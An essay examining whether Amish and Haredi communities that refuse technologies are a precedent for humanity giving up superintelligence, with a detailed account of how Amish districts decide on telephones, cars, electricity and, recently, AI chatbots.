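# Communities that refuse technologies, and whether they are a precedent for giving up superintelligence

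## The argument from communities that refuse technology

Some religious communities decide together which technologies their members may use, and they reject many that their neighbours take for granted. The best known are the Amish of North America, most of whom travel by horse and buggy and many of whom keep the telephone out of the house. Members of such communities often say they live better for these refusals. Since 2000, writers alarmed by genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have cited these communities as evidence that people can reject a powerful technology and still live well. Some of these writers go further and conclude that humanity as a whole could decline to build its most powerful technologies and lose nothing that matters.

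That debate now centres on superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and which no one has yet built. People who want it never to exist usually argue that it could kill everyone. The Amish example bears on what people lose by going without a technology, not on whether superintelligence is that dangerous.

### The communities

The Amish are a Christian group of Swiss and Alsatian origin who now live mainly in the United States. *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy* (2024), from the radio station WYSU, reports that there are more than 380,000 Amish in North America and that their number doubles about every 20 years. Those estimates come from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College. The center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026* (2026) counts every group that uses horse-and-buggy transport but excludes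 car-driving groups such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that adopts the car therefore drops out of the statistics, so the growth they show is among groups that still refuse it.

The Old Order Amish, the largest branch, refuse less technology than their reputation suggests. Most Amish live with a mixture of old and very new technology, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly observed in *What Technology Wants* (2010), though by default they are reluctant to adopt something new, unlike other Americans. They practice selective adoption, which means accepting, restricting or refusing each technology according to its expected effect on the community. Each church district records these decisions in its Ordnung, a set of rules that members review and affirm twice a year.

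The Haredim are strictly traditional Orthodox Jews, including Hasidic groups, with their largest populations in Israel and the United States. Their rabbis lead decisions about technology, and many restrict television and the open internet. Amish and Haredi communities both live inside a host society, a larger society that they trade with and whose roads and hospitals they use.

### Relinquishment

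*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), the essay that gave the debate its vocabulary, mentions neither community. Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote it for the magazine *Wired*. He said his unease began with a conversation in autumn 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought intelligent machines were very far off, but he now estimated that by 2030 engineers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day, enough to make an intelligent robot possible.

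Joy feared genetics and nanotechnology as well as robotics. Products of all three could copy themselves, and a small group could make them with knowledge alone, whereas the builders of nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information. He considered leaving Earth, but that would abandon most people, and the same troubles might follow those who left. He also considered defensive shields, but these might prove as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. A nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, for instance, could attack the biosphere. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

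Relinquishment is a deliberate decision not to develop a technology, which is different from declining to use one that already exists. Joy's model was the United States' abandonment of biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons. In his account, the United States gave up biological weapons because they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that pursued them would add to the threats against itself.

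Joy's essay also makes a much less developed case that humanity would lose little by giving up a technology. He quoted Thoreau's remark that people are rich in proportion to the things they can afford to let alone, wrote that there is a limit to our material needs, and cited the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the pursuit of knowledge is the key to happiness. He offered hardly any evidence for these claims. A community that had refused some technologies for generations would be better evidence than Thoreau's remark, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben cited one, the Amish, in *Enough* (2003).

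Joy's readers argued mostly about whether relinquishment was feasible and about his motives. Singularity Weblog describes a huge outcry in which critics called him a Luddite, after the English workers who smashed machines, though he had rejected that label in the essay. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic.

### A lost future in which humanity survives

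Another objection to relinquishment would apply even if every government agreed to it. Humanity might survive but lose most of what its future could have held.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea alongside the risk of extinction and called such outcomes "crunches". The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* summarises them as cases in which humanity's potential to enhance itself indefinitely is "forever eliminated, although humanity continues". Its examples include social or governmental pressure that ends technological development. Bostrom later defined existential risk to include the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of intelligent life from Earth for desirable future development. A plainer name is curtailed potential, meaning a future in which humanity survives but never attains most of the value it could have.

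Read literally, the definition implies that a permanent ban on superintelligence could itself be the kind of disaster that the ban's supporters want to avert. Whether it would be depends on how much humanity could achieve without superintelligence, and on whether later generations could lift the ban.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures." One of these is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value." A world of contented farmers hardly fits that description. But Ord also warns that preserving humanity forever as it is now could squander its legacy and give up the greater part of its potential. The complaint here is that something far better has gone out of reach, even though the lives people lead may be perfectly good.

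On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, H.F. described a future in which humans stay the dominant species for more than 10,000 years, nobody develops or permits AI as capable as people, and everyone ages and dies within about a century of birth. H.F. asked why we could not simply accept this future, and reported that most of the effective altruists with whom the question had come up thought it suboptimal or worse. Another post on the forum, *Existential risk is badly named*, suggests why agreement is hard to reach. Most ethical views give priority to preventing extinction, but they differ far more on how much weight to give stagnation that humanity survives.

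Even the definition of existential catastrophe is unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) asks whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The choice matters for relinquishment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that building superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a future worth 100 and otherwise ends in extinction, worth 0, while never building it guarantees a future worth 20. Building then has an expected value of 10. A permanent ban doubles the expected value but rules out the best outcome, so it is a gain in terms of expected value and a catastrophe, or close to one, in terms of potential.

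The Amish example bears on v, the value of a future without superintelligence, which was set at 20 on a scale where building it successfully is worth 100 and failing is worth 0. If p is the chance that building goes well, building has the higher expected value only when 100p is greater than v. A 21% chance of success is enough if v is 20, but the chance must exceed 95% if v is 95. Showing that people lose almost nothing by refusing would therefore go a long way towards settling the matter without a precise estimate of the danger.

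### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some communities refuse powerful technologies.
2. By their own values, they lose little or nothing.
3. Those values are ones that reasonable people could hold, and so are a fair measure of loss.
4. What a community can do, humanity can do.
5. Therefore humanity could forgo superintelligence at little or no loss.

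Some communities do refuse technologies. Ethan Zuckerman, who writes on technology and society, noted in Prospect that the Amish are well known for refusing cars and electricity in the home. Both are powerful technologies by any ordinary standard, but neither is comparable to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

The first problem is whose values count. Kelly stresses that religious belief drives Amish practice and that the technological consequences are secondary. A person can find that way of life reasonable without sharing the belief, and premise 3 requires only that, but the conclusion requires more. If a life without superintelligence is a small loss by Amish values, it follows that humanity would lose little if it held Amish values, or others that rank the same goods in roughly the same way. Most people do not hold such values. A parent whose child has an incurable disease may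 reasonably count a cure that never arrives as an enormous loss, however content a farming district in Ohio is. So the argument needs the further claim that the rest of humanity either has such values deep down or could come to have them.

Premise 4 has its own difficulty, because humanity has no members' meeting at which to make a decision. A review of Ord's book in the Church Times, an Anglican newspaper, objects that he treats humanity as a coherent agent and makes no reference to its traditions of wisdom teaching. The first objection applies equally to reasoning from an Amish district, whose members know one another, to a decision by the whole species. The second is more favorable to the argument, because the Amish are a working example of such a tradition.

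Many people who cite the Amish stop well short of the conclusion. In *Learning from the Amish* (2023), the political philosopher Mathias Risse argues that mainstream politics should make the regulation of technology about as central as the Amish do. Zuckerman, in an extract that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published as *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), asks for "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what we want these systems to do. In June 2026, the question "what would the Amish do" prompted an essay in the localist web magazine Front Porch Republic, *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*. These proposals need very little beyond premise 1, since people can learn from how a community deliberates and still decide to build the technology.

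### Not using, not building, preventing

The word "refuse" covers three different acts, and writers who reason from the Amish to superintelligence often slide from one to another.

The Amish mostly refuse technologies by not using them, while other people go on making them. A church district forbids its members to own cars, for example, but their neighbours outside the church can still drive. The members bear most of the burden, and a later meeting can reverse the decision.

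Relinquishment in the strict sense is when a company or country that could develop a technology decides not to. Outsiders lose out too, because people who would have bought the product never get it unless somebody else builds it. If somebody else does, the refusal has changed only who builds it and perhaps when.

Preventing a technology means ensuring that nobody builds it anywhere, which is what a fear of extinction calls for. Joy wrote that because companies were pursuing his three technologies for profit, enforcement would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom of action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website,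 they argue that designers should make AI chips and datacenters easy for regulators to shut off quickly. They add that they don't hate technology and want only to avoid human extinction.

People can easily merge refusing a technology for themselves with preventing everyone from developing it, as H.F. does in the post. H.F. first asks why we cannot accept the human condition as it was, which sounds like a decision people make about their own lives, then asks why more organisations do not propose global, strictly enforced bans on training advanced AI. In a January 2024 note, H.F. withdrew the practical half of the argument, no longer thinking a permanent stall realistic. That concession is about prevention, and leaves open whether a life without such AI would be missing anything.

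The argument looks weaker once choosing not to use a technology is separated from preventing it. The evidence for premises 1 and 2 comes from people who chose not to use something and bore the burden themselves. To protect anyone from superintelligence, the conclusion must be about preventing it, and that burden would fall on billions of people who never agreed to the values in premise 3. The danger from other people's choices also differs. A neighbour's tractor does an Amish farm little harm, so the district can leave the neighbour alone. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a single builder of superintelligence anywhere is enough to kill everyone, including a community that merely abstained.

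### Three views of what the communities prove

The first view is that a community can refuse a technology and lose nothing. McKibben is its main representative. Its defenders accept all four premises but disagree about how widely premise 4 applies.

According to the second view, refusal is a loss even to people who are content with it. Those who reason as Bostrom and Ord do can accept premise 2 as an accurate report of how the members feel, but they dispute premise 3, the claim that the members' values are a fair measure of loss. Part of their case concerns adaptive preferences, which people form by getting used to limited options. Someone who has never had a thing may not miss it, but that is little evidence that going without it is no loss.

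The third view is that each community should choose for itself. It disputes premise 4, the step from a community to humanity. Ronald Bailey gave a blunt version in *Enough Already*, his review of McKibben's book for the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that the Amish live in an open society that they can join or leave, so their case shows that technological choices "don't have to involve everyone in a given society." He and McKibben disagreed about genetic enhancement, which Bailey thought each family could accept or refuse. Others who start from the variety of cultures call such choices "Amistics", a word Neal Stephenson coined in his novel *Seveneves* (2015) for a culture's decisions about which technologies to adopt. *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, applies the word to AI.

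## How the Amish decide which technologies to accept

Each Amish church district, a congregation of roughly sixteen to twenty households, makes its own decisions about technology. There were nearly 2,200 districts by 2015, according to *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the historian Steven Nolt's study of how the Amish have dealt with cell phones. No national body has authority over the districts, but each tries to stay in fellowship with its neighbours, so before accepting something new it has to consider how they will react.

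The strength of the Amish as a precedent depends partly on how deliberately they make these decisions. If members only inherit their rules, the rules are weak evidence that people can choose to refuse a technology.

### Who has a say

A district normally has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men. The bishop cannot decide for the church. Every baptized member, man or woman, has an equal vote, and Nolt mentions anecdotal evidence that women's opinions have sometimes been decisive. But the bishop manages the agenda of the members' meetings, so he can delay formal approval of an innovation or let it gradually come into use by ignoring it.

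Much of the persuading happens outside the meetings. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, by the media scholar Lindsay Ems, draws on three years of study and interviews with about 30 leading members. She found that bishops, ministers and deacons sound people out and start public and private conversations, which can shift opinion in a close-knit district either way.

Children have no vote, and they are not accountable to the church until they ask for baptism, usually between the ages of 17 and 21. In some communities, teenagers therefore own things their parents may not, and are supposed to give them up when they join. New members promise to submit to the congregation and its Ordnung for the rest of their lives, according to *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, Diane Zimmerman Umble's (2003) history of the telephone in Amish country. The church also reminds them of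 the consequences of breaking that vow.

### What they are trying to protect

Umble describes Gelassenheit as the essence of Old Order social life. The early Anabaptists, the Protestant movement from which the Amish descend, used the word for yielding completely to the will of God. In daily life it also means yielding to elders, ministers, parents and tradition, and to one another for the sake of the community.

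Gelassenheit makes the Amish suspicious of any machine that lets a person get along without other people. Nolt reports that Amish churches see this independence as the main danger in technology and care much less than most people about efficiency. One bishop explained his church's objection to motorized transport by pointing out that when a horse gets tired you have to stop, whereas a car or a tractor can go all day.

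The other standard is separation from the world. The Amish believe they should live in the world without belonging to it, so they distrust anything that ties a household to the larger society or brings that society's ideas into the home. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher at Arizona State University, told Quartz that they rejected television because it would bring another society into their living rooms.

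Separation also gives the Amish a reason to keep old technologies that has little to do with harm. Wetmore (2007) argued in *Amish Technology* that the Amish choose technologies that reinforce values such as humility, equality and simplicity. According to a summary on the Peaceful Societies website, he also found that they like technologies that confirm their identity and make them look different from their neighbours. A buggy would set them apart even if cars were harmless.

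Donald Kraybill of Elizabethtown College, whose books are the usual starting point for research on the Amish, argues that they are under pressure from two sides. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarises his argument that modern life pulls relationships apart and takes people out of their context, which is why the Amish resist photographs and television. But they also have to make a living among non-Amish neighbours, and Kraybill calls the odd-looking rules that result "bargains struck" to survive. In a lecture that Mennonite World Review reported, he called the process a negotiation with modernity.

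The Amish can restrict a device without considering it evil in itself. Nolt quotes an Amish publication that calls using a car "hardly wrong in itself" but objects to the free use of it. Very few technologies are forbidden in every Amish group. Television is, and almost all groups also forbid air travel.

### How a new device gets in

A district has no rule about a technology it has never discussed, so a member can often just start using it. In the Quartz interview, Wetmore gives the example of a man who is fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but he has broken no rule. The district holds discussions every six months, and at the next one members talk about whether they want chainsaws in the community. They also talk a little about the man.

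Kelly describes a more orderly version in *Amish Hackers* (2009), an essay on his website, The Technium. "Ivan", his name for the typical early adopter, asks the bishop if he can try a new gadget. The bishop agrees, on condition that Ivan will give it up if the church decides that it is hurting others, and then everyone watches him. Kelly had heard that cell phones began this way, when two ministers who were also building contractors asked for permission and the bishops suggested that they keep the phones in their drivers' vans. The elders ruled against credit cards after a few Amish overspent and their families had to help them out of debt.

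Nolt describes a good deal of experimenting with what the rules leave open. A district might reaffirm its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far from the house a shared phone must stand. Members then try putting one at the end of the lane or in a shop next to the house. A person who tests the limits this way may find after a while that everyone has accepted the change, or the church may tell him, months or years later, to pull back.

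The Amish also watch what a technology does to other Americans before they decide about it. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore told Quartz. He once asked an Amish man why his people did not use cars. The man told him to look at what cars had done to Wetmore's own society and asked whether he knew his neighbours' names, and Wetmore admitted that he did not.

Some Lancaster County Amish families had phones at home within ten years of the lines reaching their settlement, and Amish contractors began using cell phones in the early 1990s, when the phones were only just becoming affordable. This does not fit Kelly's impression that the Amish adopt new technology about 50 years after everyone else, once it is cheap and its benefits and drawbacks are clear. Their neighbours were hardly ahead of them, so the Amish had to judge mostly from their own experience. Learning from others also depends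 on someone else being willing to adopt the technology first.

### Council, communion and shunning

Members review the Ordnung twice a year, at a Council service before communion. One minister told Wetmore that a council meeting is meant to find out how new ideas and inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church." The Ordnung is usually unwritten. Children absorb the rules at home, and most adults would be hard pressed to recite them all, according to a scholarly book quoted in *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules* (2024) on Amish America, a website about Amish life.

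According to Nolt, the meeting usually centres on reaffirming old custom, and anyone who wants a change always bears the burden of proof. New devices have the best chance of acceptance where little in tradition applies to them. When members reach a consensus on a new question, it becomes part of the Ordnung.

When a member breaks the rules, leaders and members generally try to resolve the conflict before they turn to church discipline, according to Amish America. The written rules of a small settlement at Stevensville, Montana, include a request that leaders apply them with patience and humility. The last resort is excommunication, followed by shunning, or social exclusion.

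The Amish have disagreed about how strictly to shun, and in Lancaster County the disagreement helped to split the church. Wetmore told Quartz that nobody in the community, including parents and siblings, may ever speak to a shunned person again, which is too absolute for the Amish as a whole. Shunning can still be devastating, according to Ems. It applies to people who joined the church and then broke their vow. Someone who grows up Amish but never joins can come home for family birthdays. The rules about technology therefore rest on a promise made as an adult, and people who break it can lose their family and friends.

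### The telephone

Between 1898 and 1912, local businessmen and farmers developed fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, which has the oldest Amish settlement in North America. Their advertisements promised market prices, a doctor in an emergency and "a social distinction in the country." Umble found that the Old Order churches saw the telephone's practical benefits but worried about its other effects. A tract that circulated in the region called the telephone "a sinful network."

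Until 1910, some Amish families had party-line phones, which neighbouring farms shared. Nolt writes that Amish households collectively disconnected them that year after a series of conflicts over gossip spread over the lines. The church concluded that a telephone call leaves out the dress, body language and silence that are part of talking face to face.

The Lancaster church also split in 1910, so this may not be a simple case of trying a technology and rejecting it. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* reports that the church lost a fifth of its members and that today's Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal issue. MAP Ministry, a mission group rather than a scholarly source, gives a somewhat different account. It says the people who left, nicknamed the Peachey Church, thought the Old Order too strict, gave up strict shunning, and accepted electricity and telephones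 in the home. Before the split, the Old Order had reached no full consensus about new gadgets. After the keenest adopters left, the majority united around more conservative rules and put firmer prohibitions into the Ordnung.

Gossip and church politics could both have contributed to the telephone ban, and they are hard to separate because the Old Order keep few written records. If politics mattered as much as MAP Ministry suggests, the ban was partly a way to distinguish those who stayed from those who had left, and it would tell us less about what telephones do to a community.

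The Amish restricted telephones but didn't give them up. The Lancaster Ordnung has banned phones in the house since 1910, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*, which relies on Kraybill. Families put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and businesspeople later moved their phones closer to their shops. Some Amish shops advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands by an outdoor phone. Jeff Brady (2013) reported for NPR on a Lancaster man who checked his voicemail about four times a day.

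### Cars and tractors

Old Order Amish will ride in a car but won't own one. Many now work in small factories, and Kelly saw a constant stream of vans taking Amish men to work, with hired drivers from outside the church.

He says the Amish adopted the ban because they noticed, when cars first appeared, that drivers went to shop or sightsee in other towns instead of visiting friends and the sick on Sundays. Wetmore, in Quartz, gives the example of someone who needs eggs. A person with a car can drive to the shop, but the trip takes half a day by horse, so a person without a car asks a neighbour. Buggies are also much alike and all go at 10 or 12 miles an hour, so it is hard to show off in one.

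Nolt thinks it is consistent for the Amish to hire drivers while refusing to own cars, because a person who rides in someone else's car gives up control and becomes indebted to that person. On the same principle, a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but may not install them in her own home. The principle also extends to companies, so a firm whose non-Amish partners hold 51% can operate well outside the Ordnung.

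Ems describes a church leader in northern Indiana, whom she calls Amos, who co-owned a large shop. It had lost $200,000 because he and his partners had been underpricing their goods. They put in a computerized sales system with no internet connection, then discussed bringing in a non-Amish majority owner so that the business could use more technology. Amos supported the idea but found the choice difficult. Ems calls such arrangements workarounds, but she argues that the inconvenience is useful to the people who choose it. Amos told her that relying on outsiders made it harder for him to use a technology in ways he thought he shouldn't, much as his Amish clothes made it harder to go to places where he didn't belong.

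Wetmore told Quartz that a community is no longer Amish once it accepts the car or television. For the car, this is partly true by definition, because researchers stop counting a group as Amish once its members drive.

The rules on tractors show the same worry about mobility. In many places an Amish farmer may keep a tractor at the barn but not take it to the field. *Technology*, a short guide to Amish practice from Elizabethtown College, lists this among the distinctions that puzzle outsiders. Kelly found that some groups allow tractors in the field if they have steel wheels, so that nobody can drive them on the road like a car. Others let a diesel engine power a thresher as long as horses pull the machine. All of these rules allow engines, so they make sense together only if the objection is to machines that can carry people away, or that do the horses' work in the field and, unlike horses,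 never have to stop.

### Electricity and heat

Most Amish groups forbid power from public utility lines but allow electricity from other sources. In some settlements, solar panels charge batteries that run buggy lights, fans and cash registers. According to the guide from Elizabethtown College, batteries are more local, controllable and independent of the outside world than power from the grid.

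Nolt adds that a household with sockets in every room is ready to plug in anything, so it has in effect decided in advance to accept new devices. The Amish prefer to decide first whether a device is worth having and then find a way to power it, such as naphtha gas for lamps or propane for refrigerators.

Compressed air shows how the rule works in a workshop. A diesel engine drives a compressor, which fills a tank, and pipes carry the air to saws, sanders and drills that have air motors instead of electric ones. Amish mechanics have also converted blenders and sewing machines. Air power has the advantage of being useless for entertainment, and one minister told Wetmore that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Inverters, which turn power from a diesel engine and batteries into ordinary household current, are a bigger risk because that current could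 run a television, but some districts allow them for adding machines and similar business equipment.

In a furniture workshop in northern Indiana, Ems found fluorescent lights and modern power tools running off a diesel generator in a small shack. The owner, a bishop she calls Leon, had a smaller generator at home for his washing machine and wells. She argues that he valued having power that was not always on. People there told her that some Amish call generators and solar panels "God's grid."

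Government rules have sometimes forced a decision. Wetmore told Quartz that new milk-safety regulations in the 1960s and 1970s required dairy farmers to chill their milk, keep it moving and deliver it every day. Some communities refused and made cheese instead. Others built propane-powered refrigeration, because farming is the work the Amish value most. They still would not deliver on Sundays, so they persuaded local wholesalers to collect the milk early on Saturday and again that night.

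A popular example about heating comes from the economist David Friedman's book *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours*. As his readers retell it, some Amish allow a heater in the living room but no central heating, because one warm room brings the family together while heated bedrooms let them drift apart. This fits Nolt's account of the home as the centre of family life. But the retelling usually specifies an electric heater, which would be odd in a house without utility power, so it is safer to treat the story as an illustration of how some Amish reason than as a rule that most districts share.

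### The black-box phone

Cell phones have given the Amish more trouble than any technology since the car. Contractors began using them because they were building houses on sites that had no phone lines yet. *Look Who's Talking* (Rheingold 1999), an article in *Wired*, described a "secret love affair with the cell phone" that was causing an uproar. Sixteen years later, Nolt found that whether to allow them was still unsettled in most places. The question had become harder because the phones now had cameras, texting and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014, an Amish businessman who had given up his own cell phone told young people in Lancaster that such phones make choices private, and that people cannot make consistently good choices alone.

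One settlement that Ems studied responded to concerns about cell phones by designing a more limited phone. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up the cell phones that many already had, because they feared that private text messages could help people carry on affairs and that smartphones would tempt them with pornography. The replacement was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network. It plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and one man whom Ems met kept his in a plywood box. The whole crew shares the phone, which cannot send texts or go online. It is a nuisance to carry, and everyone nearby can hear the call.

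Nolt came across a similar compromise in districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania. They accepted a box from a phone company that carries calls over the air to an old-fashioned cordless phone, and members who had cell phones got rid of them. Those members knew what they were giving up, so their refusal is better evidence for the argument from refusal than a rule about something members had never owned.

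### Strict districts, lenient districts and reversals

Amish districts vary so much that it is risky to generalize about what "the Amish" allow. Members of the very conservative Swartzentruber group in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, cell phones were common enough by 2015 that neighbours were likely to think all Amish people had them. Some churches forbid indoor plumbing and even riding in vehicles, according to Amish America, while members of others use tractors much like cars. The Stevensville settlement, with fewer than a dozen households, allows electricity in the home and basic cell phones for work.

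This variety lets people who dislike a decision move to another community. Ems heard that some families in northern Indiana had moved to smaller, more remote communities to live a more restrained life.

Districts also change their rules. Leon's church had only recently begun to allow photographs on identity documents, and it treated these photographs as tools for work. Leon travelled to Canada on business and could no longer get there without a passport. He believed, however, that family pictures on the wall were contrary to the Bible.

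Kerosene refrigerators caused a worse dispute in the same region in the 1980s, which Ems recounts from a study by Dachang Cong. Most members wanted the refrigerators, but some church leaders did not. Many churches eventually accepted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left for southern Michigan. Cong thought that accepting the refrigerators had helped hold the majority together, and that they were acceptable because they did not affect the visible marks of being Amish, such as buggies, plain clothes and worship at home.

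### Where popular accounts are too neat

Many people know this process through Kelly or writers who borrowed from him. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, condensed it into a method anyone could copy. In his version, the Amish start from what they value most and ask whether a technology does more harm than good by those values. An early adopter gets permission from the bishops, the community watches him, and the church then bans the device or allows it with conditions.

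The process sometimes works that way, but Nolt, Ems and Wetmore describe something looser. Wetmore's man with the chainsaw asks nobody. A trial can last for decades without a decision, as it has with cell phones. The values that Newport puts first compete with other considerations, among which Nolt lists informal discussion, sensitivity to tradition, the opinions of neighbouring districts and everyday practicality. Kelly was more careful here than some of his followers, since he wrote that the Amish often have no logical reasons for their policies.

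Popular accounts also describe the bishops as judges. Friedman's readers go further and report that in practice most members do what the bishop says, which makes him something like a dictator whose subjects can move to another district. Nolt describes a weaker bishop, who has one vote and controls the agenda. The case of the bishop who lost his position over refrigerators suggests that members can prevail when enough of them care.

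Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She thinks these members are adapting their tools to their work after long conversations with family and church, not exploiting loopholes. That may be right, but her evidence comes largely from interviews with leaders, who have an interest in presenting it that way. In one house she saw a cell phone charger on the bedroom floor, about five feet from the baby's crib. A church that keeps phones out of the house to protect family life would have trouble explaining how that serves its values.

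Scholars disagree about how to describe the pattern of Amish choices. Kraybill places the choices on a scale from traditional to modern and says that the Amish lean towards the traditional end whenever they can. Ems finds that too simple, and cites Silvano Wueschner's work on an Iowa community. One man there opened a shop with a solar-powered cash register and a refrigerator that ran off a gasoline engine. He wanted to work near home, and the modern equipment helped him live more traditionally.

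The Amish do refuse technologies, sometimes to their own disadvantage and sometimes after trying them. But some rules in the Ordnung are old customs and others mark who belongs, so a rule against a technology doesn't always mean the Amish have concluded that it does harm.

How well the procedure works also depends on the kind of device. Ems thought it might work well for technologies with limited functions, because a church can restrict the device itself, as with the black-box phone, which leaves out texting and the internet. A smartphone does many things, and she expected churches to rely more on teaching members to use such tools well. Artificial intelligence, which some Amish businesses have already begun to use, is even harder to restrict by removing functions.

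## What the Amish and Haredi Jews are deciding about AI

A church or rabbi that forbids smartphones still has to decide about artificial intelligence, because people can now talk to a chatbot over an ordinary phone line. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a toll-free number for this, and some Amish in Ohio have found it useful. Similar services alarmed Haredi rabbis in New Jersey so much that they called for a day of fasting.

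### Chatbots in Holmes County

*Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), Erik German's New York Magazine article from Holmes County, Ohio, the U.S. county with the highest concentration of Amish people, describes the Wengerds, an extended family who have taken up generative AI without much hesitation. Daniel Wengerd, a business owner and Old Order minister, took part in his congregation's decisions to ban smartphones and social media but allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and religiously filtered internet access. The decisions German lists are about devices and connections, so chatbots seem to have come in with the filtered internet.

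The men use chatbots mostly for office work, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets, according to Futurism's summary of German's report. Ian Wengerd, who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 employees, began testing a chatbot soon after it came out. He told German that he would have to close if he tried to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail. Daniel had ChatGPT help him write a Valentine's note to his wife, who found it too eloquent to be his own work.

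Lewis Wengerd, 21, had no computer nearby when his employer, a concrete contractor, asked him to research an excavating machine. His church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone. Erik Wesner retells the story in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* and calls it an Amish workaround. German tried the number himself and hung up when the lifelike voice began to spook him.

None of the people German interviewed had a smartphone, and they went online almost entirely at work, through Christian filtering services. Lewis's brother John, a 19-year-old chicken salesman and property manager, said this protected him when he was vulnerable, because he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions for half an hour. That is true of a chatbot on an office computer, but Lewis had reached one from a phone he could take to bed.

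Few Amish use AI. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimated that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. Wesner puts the settlement at around 40,000 people, so Yoder's figures imply fewer than 2,000 users, or under 5%. The estimates come from one person, and Wesner wasn't sure how they account for young people, some of whom have smartphones. An Amish reader commented under Wesner's article that she had never heard of the phone number.

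Other churches may well refuse. A man who makes a Linux computer for businesses run by the Amish and other "Plain" groups guessed to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year. People lined up to see it at a trade show in Lancaster County, he said, but some communities banned it because it was too much like an ordinary computer.

In response to German's report, *Amish Integrity?* (Ethics Alarms, 2026) accused the Amish of hypocrisy, arguing that nobody can take seriously a sect that accepts AI while it rejects grid electricity, television and cars. But the Amish don't object to modern technology as such, and a chatbot in an office, unlike a car, doesn't take anyone out of the district. A better objection is that chatbots, by the Amish's own standard, make it too easy to get along without other people. Without a chatbot, Lewis might have asked someone who owned an excavator,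 and Daniel would have had to find his own words for his wife.

Mennonites, who share the Amish's Anabaptist origins but mostly use modern technology, have begun a similar discussion. Josh Garber, who coordinates the website of the relief agency Mennonite Central Committee, wrote with Alisha Garber in *Five things Friday roundup* that generative AI weakens people's thinking, divides congregations, depends on stolen work and harms the environment. He argued that using AI in church can drive people away, "whereas not using AI has no negative impact," but this claim covers only uses such as sermon images and event flyers. His own agency did not refuse AI, and he sat on the committee that developed its policy, which allows new uses if they fit the agency's values.

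### Haredi bans since 2023

Haredi rabbis began to ban AI within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In April 2023, the 16 members of the rabbinical court in New Square, New York, signed an edict against it, according to Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). The village is the centre of the Skverer Hasidim, a small sect. The rabbis compared AI to the internet without filters and warned that it would expose users to obscenity and heresy. They also wrote that people could reach AI through "even simple phones," in a passage quoted in Israel365 News' *Hasidic rabbis rule* (2023).

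Yossi Gestetner, a marketing executive active in the Hasidic community, thought the edict very unusual. He said in The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* that many rabbis only recommend limits on the internet, such as not keeping a computer at home. The closest precedent he could think of was a decree against television in the 1950s. A more recent precedent is the internet ban that 29 Haredi rabbis issued in January 2000 (Sapir, 2023).

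Haredi leaders failed to ban the internet. In 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, to hear their leaders denounce it. Ayala Fader, who has written a book about technology and Haredi life, told the journalist Louis Keene that the leaders originally wanted a total ban, but quickly realized they couldn't have one and settled for filters. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that Haredi communities now depend on the internet for much of their income, because online selling lets women work from home and men stay anonymous.

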